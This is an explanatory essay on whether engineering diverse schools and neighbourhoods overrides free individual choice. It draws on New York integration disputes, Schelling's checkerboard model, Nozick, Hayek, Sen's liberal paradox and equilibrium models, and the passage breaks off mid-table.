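# Emergent and engineered diversity: does promoting a mixed outcome constrain free individual choice?

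## The claim, the objection and the terms used to test them

In a decentralised system, each participant chooses for itself and no one sets the overall result. Families pick homes and schools, drivers pick roads, and the mix of people in each street or classroom follows from those separate choices. Such a mix is an aggregate pattern, a property of the whole that no single participant chooses. It is an emergent outcome if nobody intended it, and an engineered outcome if someone aimed at it by changing rules, prices, information or how the options are presented. The idea that order can arise without a designer goes back at least to the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson in 1767. The economist Friedrich Hayek later made "spontaneous order" central to his case for markets. Whether people want the order that arises is a separate question, which becomes pressing when the unplanned pattern separates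 groups of people. Can anyone then make the pattern more diverse without overriding the wishes of the people who produced it?

### A dispute over New York's schools

New Yorkers have argued about this for a decade. In February 2016 Carmen Fariña, then the city's schools chancellor, told parents on the Lower East Side that she wanted diversity to arise "organically". "I don't want to see mandates," she added, according to WNYC's *One District's Diversity Plan Rests in Chancellor's Hands* (2016). Leaders of the local school district, District 1, had proposed a system called controlled choice. Parents would still name the schools they wanted, but an algorithm would also consider whether each child was eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, a rough marker of low income. Fariña said only that she would consider the proposal.

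Fariña had given her reasons the previous October, at a forum on the Upper West Side. She said that diversity was good for all students, but that not all families valued it equally and any attempt to impose it from outside would need their support. "Parents make choices," she told the crowd, according to Chalkbeat's *On Upper West Side, Fariña says school integration can’t be forced* (2015).

Critics of later plans were sharper. In Education Next's *Even More Social Engineering in New York Schools*, which the Fordham Institute dates to November 2019, Chester Finn, president emeritus of that education think tank, wrote that "managed choice" has something in common with forced busing. In both, he argued, experts move children about to pursue their own picture of a better society, and nobody trusts the parents. He was writing about a plan for the eleven middle schools of Brooklyn's District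 15, eight of which met their enrolment targets in the first year, up from three the year before. Reason used a similar label in the title of *Even Social Engineers Don't Want Their Kids Used as Demographic Pawns*. In a reply to Finn, the NYU Metro Center treated "social engineering" as a stock conservative insult for government planning. Jill Bloomberg, a Brooklyn principal, had already answered Fariña more bluntly. "The segregation wasn't organic, and the integration is not going to be organic either," she said at a panel covered in Chalkbeat's *educators on front line of desegregation debate* (2016).

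The dispute continues. At a town hall in October 2026, the current New York City schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, argued that desegregation must start with agreement in each community, not with orders from the top. *Nikole Hannah-Jones challenges Chancellor Kamar Samuels on NYC school integration* (Zimmer, 2026) describes jeers from an audience of roughly 800. Samuels insisted that he and his interviewer, the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones, shared the goal and differed "on the how" (Gould, 2026, *Parents grumble as NYC schools chancellor dodges calls for NYC schools integration*). Less than a week later, a member of a parents' council passed on other families' thanks to him for defending parent choice (Gould, 2026, *After being booed at integration forum, NYC chancellor praised*). The city expects to publish a plan with a section on integration within weeks. Fewer than 2 per cent of its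 schools reflect its demographics, according to a figure cited in *Mamdani's schools chancellor to announce NYC education plan. Will it satisfy critics?* (Kim, 2026).

### Schelling's checkerboard

Both camps assume something about how a divided pattern arises. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known reason to be cautious about such assumptions. *Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1969) examined how much an observer can infer about people's preferences just from the fact that they live apart. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) developed the answer with a game of solitaire that a reader can play with pennies, nickels and a large sheet of paper.

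The board has 13 rows and 16 columns, 208 squares in all. Schelling scattered 138 counters of two kinds over it at random, in about equal numbers, and left the remaining squares empty. A counter's neighbours are whatever counters sit on the eight squares around it. If *s* of them are of its own kind and *d* of the other, the counter stays put so long as

*s* / (*s* + *d*) ≥ 1/2.

If the share is lower, the counter is discontented and moves to the nearest empty square where the condition holds. The player moves discontented counters one at a time. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the counter leaves and the one it joins, so some content counters become discontented and have to move too. The game ends when no counter is discontented.

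At the start, 43 of the 138 counters were discontented, and on average about half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind (53 per cent for one kind, 46 for the other). By the end of one run, those shares had risen to about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of counters with no neighbours of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. Schelling then played the same starting board in a different order and got an even more divided result. According to Hayes (2013), families who would have been happy with a 50–50 mix usually end up with about 80 per cent like neighbours.

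Separation depended heavily on the threshold, the minimum share of like neighbours a counter needed to stay where it was. At a threshold of about one-third, separation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. At one-half, the ratio was above four to one. Schelling attributes this to several effects that compound. With a higher threshold, more counters start below it, each counter that moves settles among more of its own kind, and each departure or arrival pushes more of the other counters below the threshold.

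Two further details affect what an observer may infer. A chessboard pattern of the two kinds would also have met the one-half demand everywhere except at the edges, so the rule permits a mixed pattern, but separate moves from a random start did not produce one. In another version, Schelling required each counter to have three neighbours of its own kind and set no condition on the rest, yet like neighbours still came to just over 75 per cent. Pancs and Vriend later obtained separation even from agents who strictly prefer perfect integration.

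Schelling's model is not a history of any real city. He ran it by hand, called his samples too small for serious generalisation, and left out both organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor. He accepted that his mechanism might rank third in importance behind those two on grounds of civil rights and social equity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a notebook entry called *The Schelling Model* (2012), admires the model as a demonstration that individual actions can add up to something nobody wants, but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. These two judgements are compatible. The model shows that strong separation can arise without a strong wish for it, so separation alone is poor evidence of such a wish. Finding out how strong the wish is in a given place requires other evidence.

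### The override argument

Neither Fariña nor Finn laid out a chain of reasoning, but the worry behind their remarks has a definite structure. Call it the override argument:

1. The pattern that arises from free choice reflects what people prefer.
2. A different pattern requires some people to choose differently.
3. Making them choose differently overrides their preferences.
4. So engineering diversity constrains free choice.

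The philosopher Robert Nozick made a famous version of this argument about the distribution of wealth. Finn himself would probably have reservations about step 1, since he concedes that many parents settle for inferior schools that are safe and convenient. Testing the steps requires a few terms from economics and psychology.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A person's ranking of the possible outcomes | A mother ranks a mixed school nearby above a mixed school far away, and both above a school where her son would be the only child of his group. |
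| Stated preference | What a person says they want, in a survey or on an application form | A father writes the dual-language school first on the form. |
| Revealed preference | The ranking an observer infers from what a person actually chooses | A family pays a higher rent to live in one school's zone, and an economist infers that it values the school more than the money. |
| Heuristic | A rule of thumb that turns information into a choice without comparing all the options | A parent considers only the schools that friends have mentioned. |
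| Externality | An effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser does not take into account | A family leaves a mixed block, and the neighbours of its own group who stay become a smaller minority. |
| Equilibrium | A state in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice | In a fully divided city where nobody wants to be the only one of their group on the street, no family gains by moving across first. |
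| Pareto improvement | A change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off, by their own rankings | Two pupils swap school places, each gets a school they rank higher, and nobody else minds. |
| Mechanism | A rule that turns participants' choices or reports into an outcome | District 1's proposed algorithm would have turned parents' choices and lunch eligibility into school places. |

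A person's choice reveals, at most, how they rank the options open to them at that moment, given what everyone else is doing. Nobody on the checkerboard ever chooses between a mixed board and a divided one, yet step 1 treats the overall pattern as if it were a revealed preference. Opponents of step 1 develop this objection in three ways.

One group points to externalities. A counter that moves improves its own position but also changes the ratio for up to sixteen others, eight around the square it left and eight around the square it took. The rule does not account for those effects. Schelling concluded more generally that "unregulated behavior does not necessarily reflect preferences about its results". People acting alone can usually change only their own place within the result.

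A different objection is that heuristics shape a pattern through what people notice. In Schelling's example, a professor looking for a house hears about vacancies from other professors, and therefore mostly about neighbourhoods where professors already live. The professor may take the first decent house and end up in an academic enclave without particularly wanting to live in one. An observer who inferred from the map that the professor preferred to live near other academics would be wrong, or at least would have no way of knowing.

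Barriers are the most concrete of the three. In the Metropolitan Planning Council's *Organic is for apples*, a Chicago planner answered both Fariña and Ben Carson, the US housing secretary, who had called active integration efforts a "social engineering scheme". She wrote that 98 per cent of the home loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration between 1934 and 1962 went to white borrowers, and that until 1950 the agency officially supported covenants barring black families from new suburbs. A housing pattern with that history is already largely engineered. In New York, zone lines and selective admissions still limit which schools parents can choose. At the panel that Chalkbeat reported in 2016, Hannah-Jones said that many parents want integrated schools but find very few. Schelling had noticed the same about housing. In most American cities of his day, a family could easily find a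 nearly all-white or nearly all-black area, but could hardly find a mixed one that would stay mixed.

These objections call for different remedies. If barriers alone produced the pattern, removing them might be enough. Schelling doubted that it would be, because a division that began with income differences could outlast them once people had started to sort by colour. Preferences also matter. When the city proposed in 2015 to move some families from the zone of P.S. 199, a sought-after school, to that of P.S. 191, which served mostly poor children, some parents threatened to leave the district. Step 1 therefore fails as a general rule, but it may be partly true in a particular neighbourhood, and we would need evidence to determine how far.

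Step 2 is mostly simple arithmetic, but it is incomplete where places are scarce. If 300 families want 100 seats, a school that fills them by lottery may enrol a different mix from one that fills them by test score, even though no family has changed its list.

Defenders of deliberate diversity have answers to step 3. An incentive, such as a free bus to a school across town, makes one option more attractive, and the family still picks whatever it ranks highest. A reserve gives a group first claim on some seats and releases any that the group does not use, while families still rank schools as they like. A change of presentation alters what people see but leaves the options themselves unchanged. In all these cases, some people may choose or receive something different without anyone overruling their judgement. Finn replies that many families dislike manipulation and will go to great lengths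 to escape it. That is a fair warning about whether a scheme will work, but it does not by itself show that the scheme overrides a preference.

### Four things "constrain" can mean

The conclusion in step 4 depends on the word "constrain", which is loose. An official can constrain a choice by removing an option, as the P.S. 199 rezoning would have done for families just outside the new line. This is the clearest case of constraint, and the override argument is strongest here.

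Raising an option's price is milder. A city that charges drivers to enter the centre keeps the road open to anyone who pays, although the charge is a greater burden on poor drivers than on rich ones. Making the alternative more attractive changes how the options compare in a similar way, without taking anything away. Fariña, for example, favoured dual-language programmes to draw middle-class parents to schools they had avoided.

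An official can also give someone else a prior claim to the option. Controlled choice in District 1 might have done this. A popular school would have stayed on every family's form, but some applicants' chances of a seat would have fallen. Those families would have been worse off by their own ranking, so the change would not have been a Pareto improvement. But a school with more applicants than seats must turn some away under any rule. Selection by test scores also gives some children a prior claim, and a family that loses under the new rule had its advantage only because of the old one, so it makes sense to compare one rule with another.

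Lastly, an official or a private group can change how people come across the option. School tours are a small example. Residents of Beverly, a neighbourhood in Chicago, went further. From the 1970s on, they identified estate agents who would show black buyers houses throughout the area, and they got homeowners to sign pledges against agents who spread panic to force sales. The Metropolitan Planning Council post gives Beverly's population as 62 per cent white and 34 per cent black, between neighbouring areas that were 91 per cent white and 98 per cent black. Buyers there saw more houses than before, and it would be odd to call that a constraint on them. But the figures cannot establish how much of the mix is due to the programme, because there is no comparable neighbourhood that went without it.

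How much any of these measures constrains people also depends on their alternatives. A parent leader on the Upper West Side, quoted in Chalkbeat's 2015 report, said the authorities could do nothing to force families to attend P.S. 191. Families with money can choose a private school or move. Finn concluded that such plans are hardest on those with the least, and this point holds even if one rejects the rest of his case.

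### Two meanings of diversity

According to WNYC's *Talk of School Diversity Follows Fariña to the Upper West Side* (2015), Fariña used to begin discussions of diversity by asking people what they meant by the word, which she wanted to cover disability, language and income as well as ethnicity. Diversity in each of these senses is a mix of people in a place, and one can measure it by counting who is there.

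Researchers who study groups of interacting decision-makers often use "diversity" differently, to mean a mix of methods among the choosers. The standard setting is the minority game. In the version described in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, an odd number *N* of agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step, and those on the less popular side win, like drivers who take the emptier road. Each agent has a few randomly drawn strategies and favours the one with the best score so far. If all agents start with the same scores, many of them switch together and crowd onto one side. In *Dynamical Mechanisms in Multi-agent Systems*, Wong and his co-authors give each agent *R* bonus points, spread at random over its strategies before play begins. They call the ratio *R*/*N* the diversity of the population, and raising it reduces this wasteful crowding.

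The two kinds of diversity, in how people decide and in who ends up where, can vary independently. In Schelling's main example every counter follows the same rule, so there is no mix of methods, and the counters end up with little mix of neighbours. In the minority game the agents belong to no groups, so there is nobody to integrate. A planner who wanted a more even spread across roads or schools could try to change either who goes where or how people decide.

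## Arguments from liberty and theorems of social choice

Step 1 of the override argument, the claim that a freely formed pattern reflects what people prefer, is the easiest step to attack. Robert Nozick and Friedrich Hayek, two of the argument's most important contributors, do not need this claim. Nozick argued from rights, and Hayek argued from the limits of what a planner can know. Either argument could hold even if everyone on a divided street would rather live on a mixed one.

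### Nozick's basketball player

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) opens with the claim that individuals have rights, and that nobody may do certain things to them without violating those rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, even to produce a better overall result. His reason is that a society is not a larger person who can accept a loss now for a gain later. "There are only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives," he wrote. On this view, officials who impose a loss on one family for the good of the community are using that family to benefit others. The encyclopedia entry points out that even if one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss, Nozick needs a further premise to show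 that imposing the loss is wrong, and that he does not separate the two claims.

He then turns to the distribution of wealth. Under a patterned principle, the justice of a distribution depends on how well it fits a formula, such as equal shares or shares according to need. Under Nozick's own entitlement theory, it depends on history. Holdings are just if their owners acquired them justly or received them by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to them.

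To set the two approaches against each other, he asks readers to pick the pattern they like best and imagine that their society has achieved it perfectly. Call this distribution D1. Wilt Chamberlain, one of the great basketball players of the day, now signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every ticket to his team's home games. Over the season, a million people attend. He receives

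1,000,000 × $0.25 = $250,000,

which is far above the average income and more than anyone else has. The new distribution, D2, no longer fits the pattern. Yet everyone was entitled to their money under D1, the fans parted with it gladly, and people who dislike basketball still have exactly what they had before. Nozick asks on what ground anyone could call D2 unjust.

To preserve D1, officials would have to stop the fans from paying Chamberlain or take the money from him afterwards. Because people keep making gifts and bargains, Nozick concluded that no patterned principle can hold for long without "continuous interference with people's lives". He thought socialism faced the same problem. Even in a society that met everyone's needs, Chamberlain might play extra games after his day's work in return for something he wanted, and the authorities would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting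 adults".

The Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns*, a sympathetic account, draws a stronger conclusion from the example, that patterned principles contradict themselves. A supporter of equal shares might accept some loss of liberty for the sake of equality, but also believes that D1 gave each person a just claim to a share. It is hard to see what that claim means if people may not spend their shares.

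A parallel argument can be made about diversity. Suppose every street in a city starts with whatever mix the reader thinks ideal. Some families move to be near relatives, and others take jobs across town. Every sale is voluntary, but the proportions shift, and Schelling's checkerboard model shows how a moderate demand for similar neighbours can turn such shifts into separation. To restore the original mix, it seems an official must block some sales or order some families to move, although none of them has wronged anybody. This form of the override argument would hold even if every resident regretted the result.

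### Grown orders and made orders

Hayek's case rests on a distinction he set out in the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). A made order, or *taxis*, such as an army or a firm, is one that someone has arranged for a purpose. A grown order, or *kosmos*, forms when many separate elements follow common rules and adjust to what is immediately around them. Languages and markets are social examples. Hayek also used a school experiment in which iron filings on a sheet of paper settle along the lines of force of a magnet underneath. The experimenter can predict the general shape and change it by moving the magnet, but cannot predict where any one filing will end up. A grown order can be more complicated than a made one, which is limited to what its maker can grasp.

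The limit matters because knowledge is spread among many people. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek imagined that tin had become scarcer. The price rises and users of tin buy less, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or a new industry has started buying. No planner could have gathered all the facts about who could most easily do without tin.

A similar argument applies to schools. A mother might know that her son panics on crowded buses and that his grandmother, who could collect him, lives next to one of the schools they can choose. No application form covers all such facts, so an official who moves the boy to improve a ratio does so without knowing them.

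This is a good reason to let families rank schools for themselves, but a weaker reason to expect their separate choices to produce an outcome they want. Anyone who uses tin has to pay for it, so the price reflects what other users need. A family that leaves a mixed street pays nothing for the change in its neighbours' surroundings. Buyers can learn something about demand from house prices, but only for streets as they are now. A mixed street that does not exist has no price, and families have no easy way to learn how many others would like to live there.

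In the same volume, Hayek accepted that a spontaneous order may rest entirely on rules that somebody designed. He set requirements for the form of those rules, which should be general and known in advance, apply to people whom the lawmaker cannot identify, and leave those people free to pursue their own aims. These requirements would allow a lottery for seats at popular schools but rule out an order moving one named child.

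Reserving school places for poor pupils is harder to classify under Hayek's view. The city publishes the rule beforehand and applies it to every applicant, but it chooses the rule for the mix that will result, and Hayek distrusted rules aimed at particular results for particular groups. A person could reject that distrust and still accept his argument about knowledge. To run the reserve, the city needs to know each family's income and its list of schools, but not the reasons for its choices.

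### Cohen's reply and the libertarian answer

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1995) gave the best-known reply to Nozick in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, a chapter that began as a 1977 essay. Its subtitle, "how patterns preserve liberty", reverses Nozick's slogan.

Cohen argued that even people who stay away from the games are affected. They keep the same shares, but what they can do with them depends partly on what everyone else holds. A man who is much richer than his neighbours can outbid them for houses and may gain power over them in other ways. Children not yet born will grow up with the consequences. The fans' consent does not settle the matter either, because someone may happily pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain without having considered, let alone approved, the position that a million such payments give him. *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016), a post on the academic blog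 Crooked Timber, raises the same problem of third parties and criticises Nozick for not addressing it, but Nozick does briefly raise the question, in a footnote to the example, of whether a transfer might change a third party's options.

Cohen also replies that a pattern can protect liberty. If large holdings give some people power over others, a rule that limits holdings may leave most people with more choices. Private property itself also restricts people. If anyone other than the owner tries to walk across a field, the police will remove them. The philosopher Ralf Bader makes the general point in *Liberty and justice* that enforcing any distribution limits the freedom of whoever does not hold the thing in question.

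Jacobin's *How Capitalism Undermines Freedom* (2024) presents Cohen's reply as a refutation, but libertarians have an answer. They can define liberty as freedom to do what one has a right to do. Bader calls this a moralised conception and sets out three cases:

- A person is free to do something if they have no duty not to do it and nobody prevents them by violating their rights.
- A person is unfree to do it if they have no such duty but somebody does prevent them by violating their rights.
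- If they have a duty not to do it, preventing them takes away no liberty, because they were never at liberty to do it.

On this definition, a fence does not reduce a trespasser's liberty. Chamberlain's neighbours also lose no liberty when he outbids them for a house, since they had no right to buy it at the price they could afford.

Bader shows that, on this answer, we have to know who holds which rights before we can say whether a restriction reduces anyone's liberty, so we cannot appeal to liberty to decide which rights people should have. An egalitarian could use the same definition and say that people have a right only to transfers that preserve the pattern, and that banning other transfers therefore takes away no liberty. The Chamberlain example then presupposes the entitlement theory and cannot support it. Defining liberty as not being stopped avoids this circularity, but it removes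 Nozick's advantage, because his own system also stops people from doing some things.

The dilemma seems sound to me as a matter of logic, but it does not make every restriction equal.

Being ordered out of one's home is worse than being outbid for someone else's, and a person who counts every restriction can still accept this.

### Nobody owns the mix

The Chamberlain example depends on each fan having received money to spend under the initial distribution, D1. Nobody receives such a share under a pattern of neighbourhoods or classrooms. A family that sells its house disposes of the house, and the new ratio on the street is a side effect. The Fraser Institute describes a contradiction in giving people a title and then forbidding them to use it, but this does not arise on a mixed street because the residents were never given a title to the mix.

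Nozick's argument still applies to some of the means of promoting a mixed outcome. An order forbidding a family to sell its house to buyers from a particular group interferes with the family's holding in just the way he describes. But the estate agents who widened black buyers' search in Beverly did not interfere with anyone's holdings.

Public schools differ again, because no family owns a seat before the city assigns it. A city that replaces test scores with a lottery therefore takes nothing from anyone in Nozick's sense. He would have objected instead to the taxes that pay for the schools, since his minimal state only protects people's rights and enforces their contracts. Someone who accepts public schools has already rejected his theory and needs a separate argument for preferring one admissions rule to another.

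Nozick's book also complicates any defence of the existing housing map, because his entitlement theory protects holdings only if their history is just and includes a principle for rectifying past injustice. He conceded that such injustice might be serious enough to justify a more extensive state for a time. The Federal Housing Administration's record of favouring white borrowers is an obvious candidate for examination under that principle.

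His last chapter describes a framework of many communities, whose members may agree to restrictions that a state could not impose on them. Residents could presumably agree to keep their neighbourhood mixed. But they could also agree to keep newcomers out, as white owners did with racial covenants, so the consent of existing residents is not enough to justify a restriction.

### Sen's liberal paradox

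Respecting people's rights can conflict with giving people what they prefer, though defenders of free choice often assume the two amount to the same thing. The economist Amartya Sen showed this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), a paper in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's rankings into one decision. In his everyday examples, the colour of your walls is your own business even if most of the community would like them white, and so is whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

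Sen looked for a rule that takes everyone's ranking of complete states of society and produces a social ranking without cycles. He set three conditions:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule must work whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. **Weak Pareto condition.** If everyone ranks *x* above *y*, society ranks *x* above *y*.
3. **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states: however that person ranks the pair, society ranks it the same way.

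The third condition is weak, because one pair of states each is enough, and the two states might differ only in how somebody sleeps. Sen nevertheless proved that no rule can meet all three conditions.

His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it (*P*), or Lewd reads it (*L*), or nobody does (*N*). Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would sooner suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy it, but would be even more amused to see Prude read it. Writing > for "is better than", their rankings are:

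Prude: *N* > *P* > *L*

Lewd: *P* > *L* > *N*

Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's affair, so society must rank *N* above *P*. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's affair, so society must rank *L* above *N*. Both of them rank *P* above *L*, so by the Pareto condition society must do so too. Together these give

*P* > *L* > *N* > *P*,

which is a cycle. Whichever state society picks, one of the conditions requires it to rank another state higher.

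The proof also works when the two pairs have no state in common. Let one person be decisive over *x* and *y*, and another over *z* and *w*. Since any rankings are allowed, suppose the first person has *w* > *x* > *y* > *z* and the second has *y* > *z* > *w* > *x*, while everyone else agrees with them that *w* > *x* and *y* > *z*. The first person's right gives *x* > *y*, and the second's gives *z* > *w*. Unanimity gives *y* > *z* and *w* > *x*, which completes the cycle *x* > *y* > *z* > *w* > *x*. If both people were decisive over the same pair, a contradiction would arise whenever they disagreed about it.

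If Prude and Lewd each exercise their rights, Lewd reads the book, although both would rather that Prude did. Step 3 of the override argument treats overriding a choice and overriding a preference as the same thing, but here a planner can satisfy their shared preference only by overriding a choice.

Sen's result can also be read in terms of side effects. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem*, say that a decisive person's choice between two states creates a strong negative externality if somebody else ranks them in the opposite order, with at least one other state in between. Lewd's choice of *L* over *N* imposes one on Prude, who ranks *N* first and *L* last. Prude's choice of *N* over *P* imposes one on Lewd. Saari and Petron prove that each person suffers at least one such externality in every cycle of Sen's kind, and that the cycles disappear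 if people are decisive only where their choices impose none. They compare this restriction with noise laws, which let people play music until somebody minds enough to complain.

Their diagnosis fits housing well, but the remedy is less attractive. Under this rule, a white owner who strongly objected to a black family next door could cancel that family's right to move in. The measure of strength is also unreliable, because adding another social state to the list can turn a weak objection into a strong one.

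Sen proposed a different remedy, summarised in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003). It relies on a liberal individual who asks society to count only those of their preferences that are compatible with other people's preferences about their own protected matters. Such a person would not ask society to act on a dislike of the neighbours. This handles the hostile owner better, but it is awkward for supporters of diversity, because a parent's wish that other families would choose the mixed school is also a wish about other people's affairs. Counting that wish while ignoring the hostile owner's requires a further reason, for example that excluding a family wrongs it and welcoming it does not.

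Prude and Lewd could also make a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Both would gain, and both would give up their rights willingly. But each would then be tempted to break the promise, and somebody would have to check that Prude was reading. These problems grow with the number of people, so hundreds of households would find it much harder to agree on who should stay and to hold one another to the agreement.

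### The conformist and the nonconformist

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard found a conflict that does not involve the Pareto condition. He strengthened minimal liberalism in a seemingly harmless way. If the colour of your walls is your own business, it should remain so whatever colour your neighbour chooses. Each person is therefore decisive over every pair of states that differ only in that person's walls.

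Suppose a conformist wants walls that match the neighbour's, and the neighbour, a nonconformist, wants walls that differ. With two colours available, there are four possible states.

| Conformist's walls | Nonconformist's walls | Who has a claim against this state | What that person would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | Nonconformist | Own walls to yellow |
| White | Yellow | Conformist | Own walls to yellow |
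| Yellow | Yellow | Nonconformist | Own walls to white |
| Yellow | White | Conformist | Own walls to white |

Each change leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first. Every state violates somebody's claim, so no choice of colours satisfies both. Saari and Petron build the same kind of cycle from a two-player game in which, whatever the players do, one of them would rather have done something else.

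The problem arises because each person's preference depends on what the other does. If the conformist simply liked white and the nonconformist simply liked yellow, their claims would be compatible.

People's preferences about where to live often depend on who else lives there. In Schelling's model, the counters on the board represent people who care only about who their neighbours are. If one group wants to live among another, and the second wants to live apart from the first, no arrangement of households can satisfy both. A law giving everyone a right to the neighbours they prefer would therefore be impossible to fulfil.

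The conflict arises only when people's wishes are opposed. Two conformists can both be satisfied if their walls are both white or both yellow, and everyone in Schelling's model ended up satisfied, so a preference for similarity does not always create conflict. But a right to be among similar people, or to be in a mixed class, is partly a right over what others do, and such rights may conflict. This caution applies to both sides in the New York dispute.

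### Rights as permitted actions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick replied to Sen that rights do not rank states of society. He argued that people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights as they choose, and that any collective decision has to work with what is left. Peter Gärdenfors (1981), Robert Sugden (1985), and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) turned this remark into a formal theory.

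The theory describes rights with a game form, which Gotoh and his co-authors write as a pair (*M*, *g*). Each person *i* has a set *M*ᵢ of permitted strategies, and *M* contains every combination of them. The function *g* gives the outcome *g*(*m*) of each combination *m*. The definition does not include preferences. Having a right means having certain actions available, which other people have a duty not to block or punish. The conformist and the nonconformist may each paint white or yellow, so although one of them is bound to be disappointed, nobody's rights have been violated.

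An example from Gaertner and colleagues, retold by Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, shows how far this departs from Sen. Two people each choose a white shirt (*w*) or a blue one (*b*), at the same time and knowing nothing of the other's preferences. Writing the first person's shirt first, they rank the results as follows:

Person 1: *ww* > *bb* > *wb* > *bw*

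Person 2: *wb* > *bw* > *ww* > *bb*

Suppose both are cautious and pick the shirt whose worst possible result is least bad. For person 1, the worst result of wearing white is *wb* and the worst result of wearing blue is *bw*, so white is safer. For person 2, the worst results are *ww* and *bb*, so white is again safer, and both wear white. Person 2 would have preferred *wb*, which differs only in person 2's own shirt, so on Sen's definition society has failed to respect person 2's right, even though person 2 chose the shirt freely.

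If both had optimistically aimed for the best possible result, person 1 would still have worn white, but person 2 would have worn blue. The preferences, options and rights are the same in both cases, and only the rule of thumb differs. An observer who saw two white shirts and inferred that person 2 was happy to match would be mistaken, which is a counterexample to step 1 of the override argument.

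Pattanaik and Xu think that game forms capture many ordinary rights better than Sen's definition does, but they find that a game form cannot express some rights if it lists permitted actions without motives. For example, an employer may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not because the worker is a Muslim, and the act of dismissal is the same in each case. Similarly, a landlord may turn down an applicant, but under anti-discrimination law may not do so because of the applicant's race.

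Sen responded that somebody still has to decide which actions to permit. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'," he wrote in 1992, in a passage that Gotoh and colleagues quote. They illustrate the problem with a smoker and a non-smoker in a public place. One game form gives the smoker a right to smoke, and another gives the non-smoker a right to clean air. To choose between them, a society has to consider the outcomes of each for the people there.

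The conflict with shared preferences also remains. If Prude and Lewd each had a copy of the book, Lewd would read it and Prude would not, though both might prefer the reverse. This could happen without anyone violating a right. Gotoh and colleagues note that later researchers proved several versions of Sen's impossibility for game forms. I think the game-form account better explains what a right to act is, but I agree with Sen that it cannot determine which rights to grant.

 

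With schools and homes, a right to act also differs from a right to a result. In another example from Gotoh and colleagues, Ann lives in a traditional town where only men propose. She may accept or refuse Edwin, but she cannot marry him unless he asks, so her right to marry is not a right to be married to Edwin. Similarly, a family's right to choose a school is a right to list it on the application. Whether the child gets a seat depends on how many seats there are, what other families list and how the city breaks ties.

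On the game-form view, a pattern violates no right if nobody changed anyone's permitted actions to produce it and everyone kept to those actions. Suppose a city sends every parent a full list of schools, and enrolment becomes more mixed as a result. Each family can do exactly what it could do before, and the same combination of choices still leads to the same outcome. The city therefore violates no right, even if it hoped for a mixed result. A divided pattern that arises purely from permitted actions also violates no right, however much the residents regret it.

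Under a reserve, families may still list any school, so their permitted actions are unchanged, but the city has altered *g*, the function that turns their lists into places. A critic can fairly reply that permission to list a school is of little use to a family with no chance of a seat there. Capturing that loss requires looking at both the family's permitted actions and its menu, the set of results it can obtain by changing its own list.

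Rezoning goes further and removes an action that families could have taken. The plan for P.S. 199 would have violated a right only if families were entitled to the old boundary, which the school authorities had also drawn.

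## Equilibrium models: whether the emergent pattern is what people prefer

A street may become divided without anyone's rights being violated and still be worse for everyone who lives on it than a mixed street would have been. Step 1 of the override argument leaves out this possibility because it assumes that people prefer the pattern their free choices produce. Economists, physicists and computer scientists can test that assumption in a model. They write down what each resident wants, let residents move until nobody can gain by moving alone, and then check whether the residents would have been happier with another arrangement.

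Schelling's checkerboard model is a weak test of whether the emergent pattern is what people prefer. An agent that wants at least half of its neighbors to be of its own kind is as satisfied in a segregated neighborhood as in an evenly mixed one, so segregation doesn't make it worse off. A better test is a model city where everyone prefers mixed neighborhoods to segregated ones.

### A city where everyone prefers an even mix

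Suppose a city has two groups, reds and greens, and let *s* be the share of a resident's neighbourhood that belongs to the resident's own group. A utility function turns this share into a number for how satisfied the resident is:

*u*(*s*) = 2*s* if *s* ≤ 1/2

*u*(*s*) = *m* + 2(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*) if *s* > 1/2

Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2018), in *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, call this function asymmetrically peaked. Satisfaction climbs from 0, when everyone nearby belongs to the other group, to 1 at an even mix, and then falls to *m* when everyone nearby belongs to the resident's own group. As long as *m* is below 1, an even mix is everyone's first choice. As long as it is above 0, people would rather be in a large majority than in a small minority. (One figure caption in the working paper prints *s* where 1 − *s* belongs, which contradicts its own statement that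 *u*(1) = *m*.)

In this example, *m* = 0.5 and two blocks each have a few empty homes. Block A has 40 reds and 60 greens, and block B has 60 reds and 40 greens. Each resident counts as part of their own block, so a red in A has *s* = 0.4 and a satisfaction of 0.8. If one red moves from A to B, B then has 61 reds among 101 residents. The mover's *s* rises to about 0.604 and their satisfaction to about 0.896, a gain of 0.096.

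The move also changes the shares for the other 199 residents.

| Residents other than the mover | Number | Satisfaction before | Satisfaction after | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reds in A | 39 | 0.800 | 0.788 | −0.47 |
| Greens in A | 60 | 0.900 | 0.894 | −0.36 |
| Reds in B | 60 | 0.900 | 0.896 | −0.24 |
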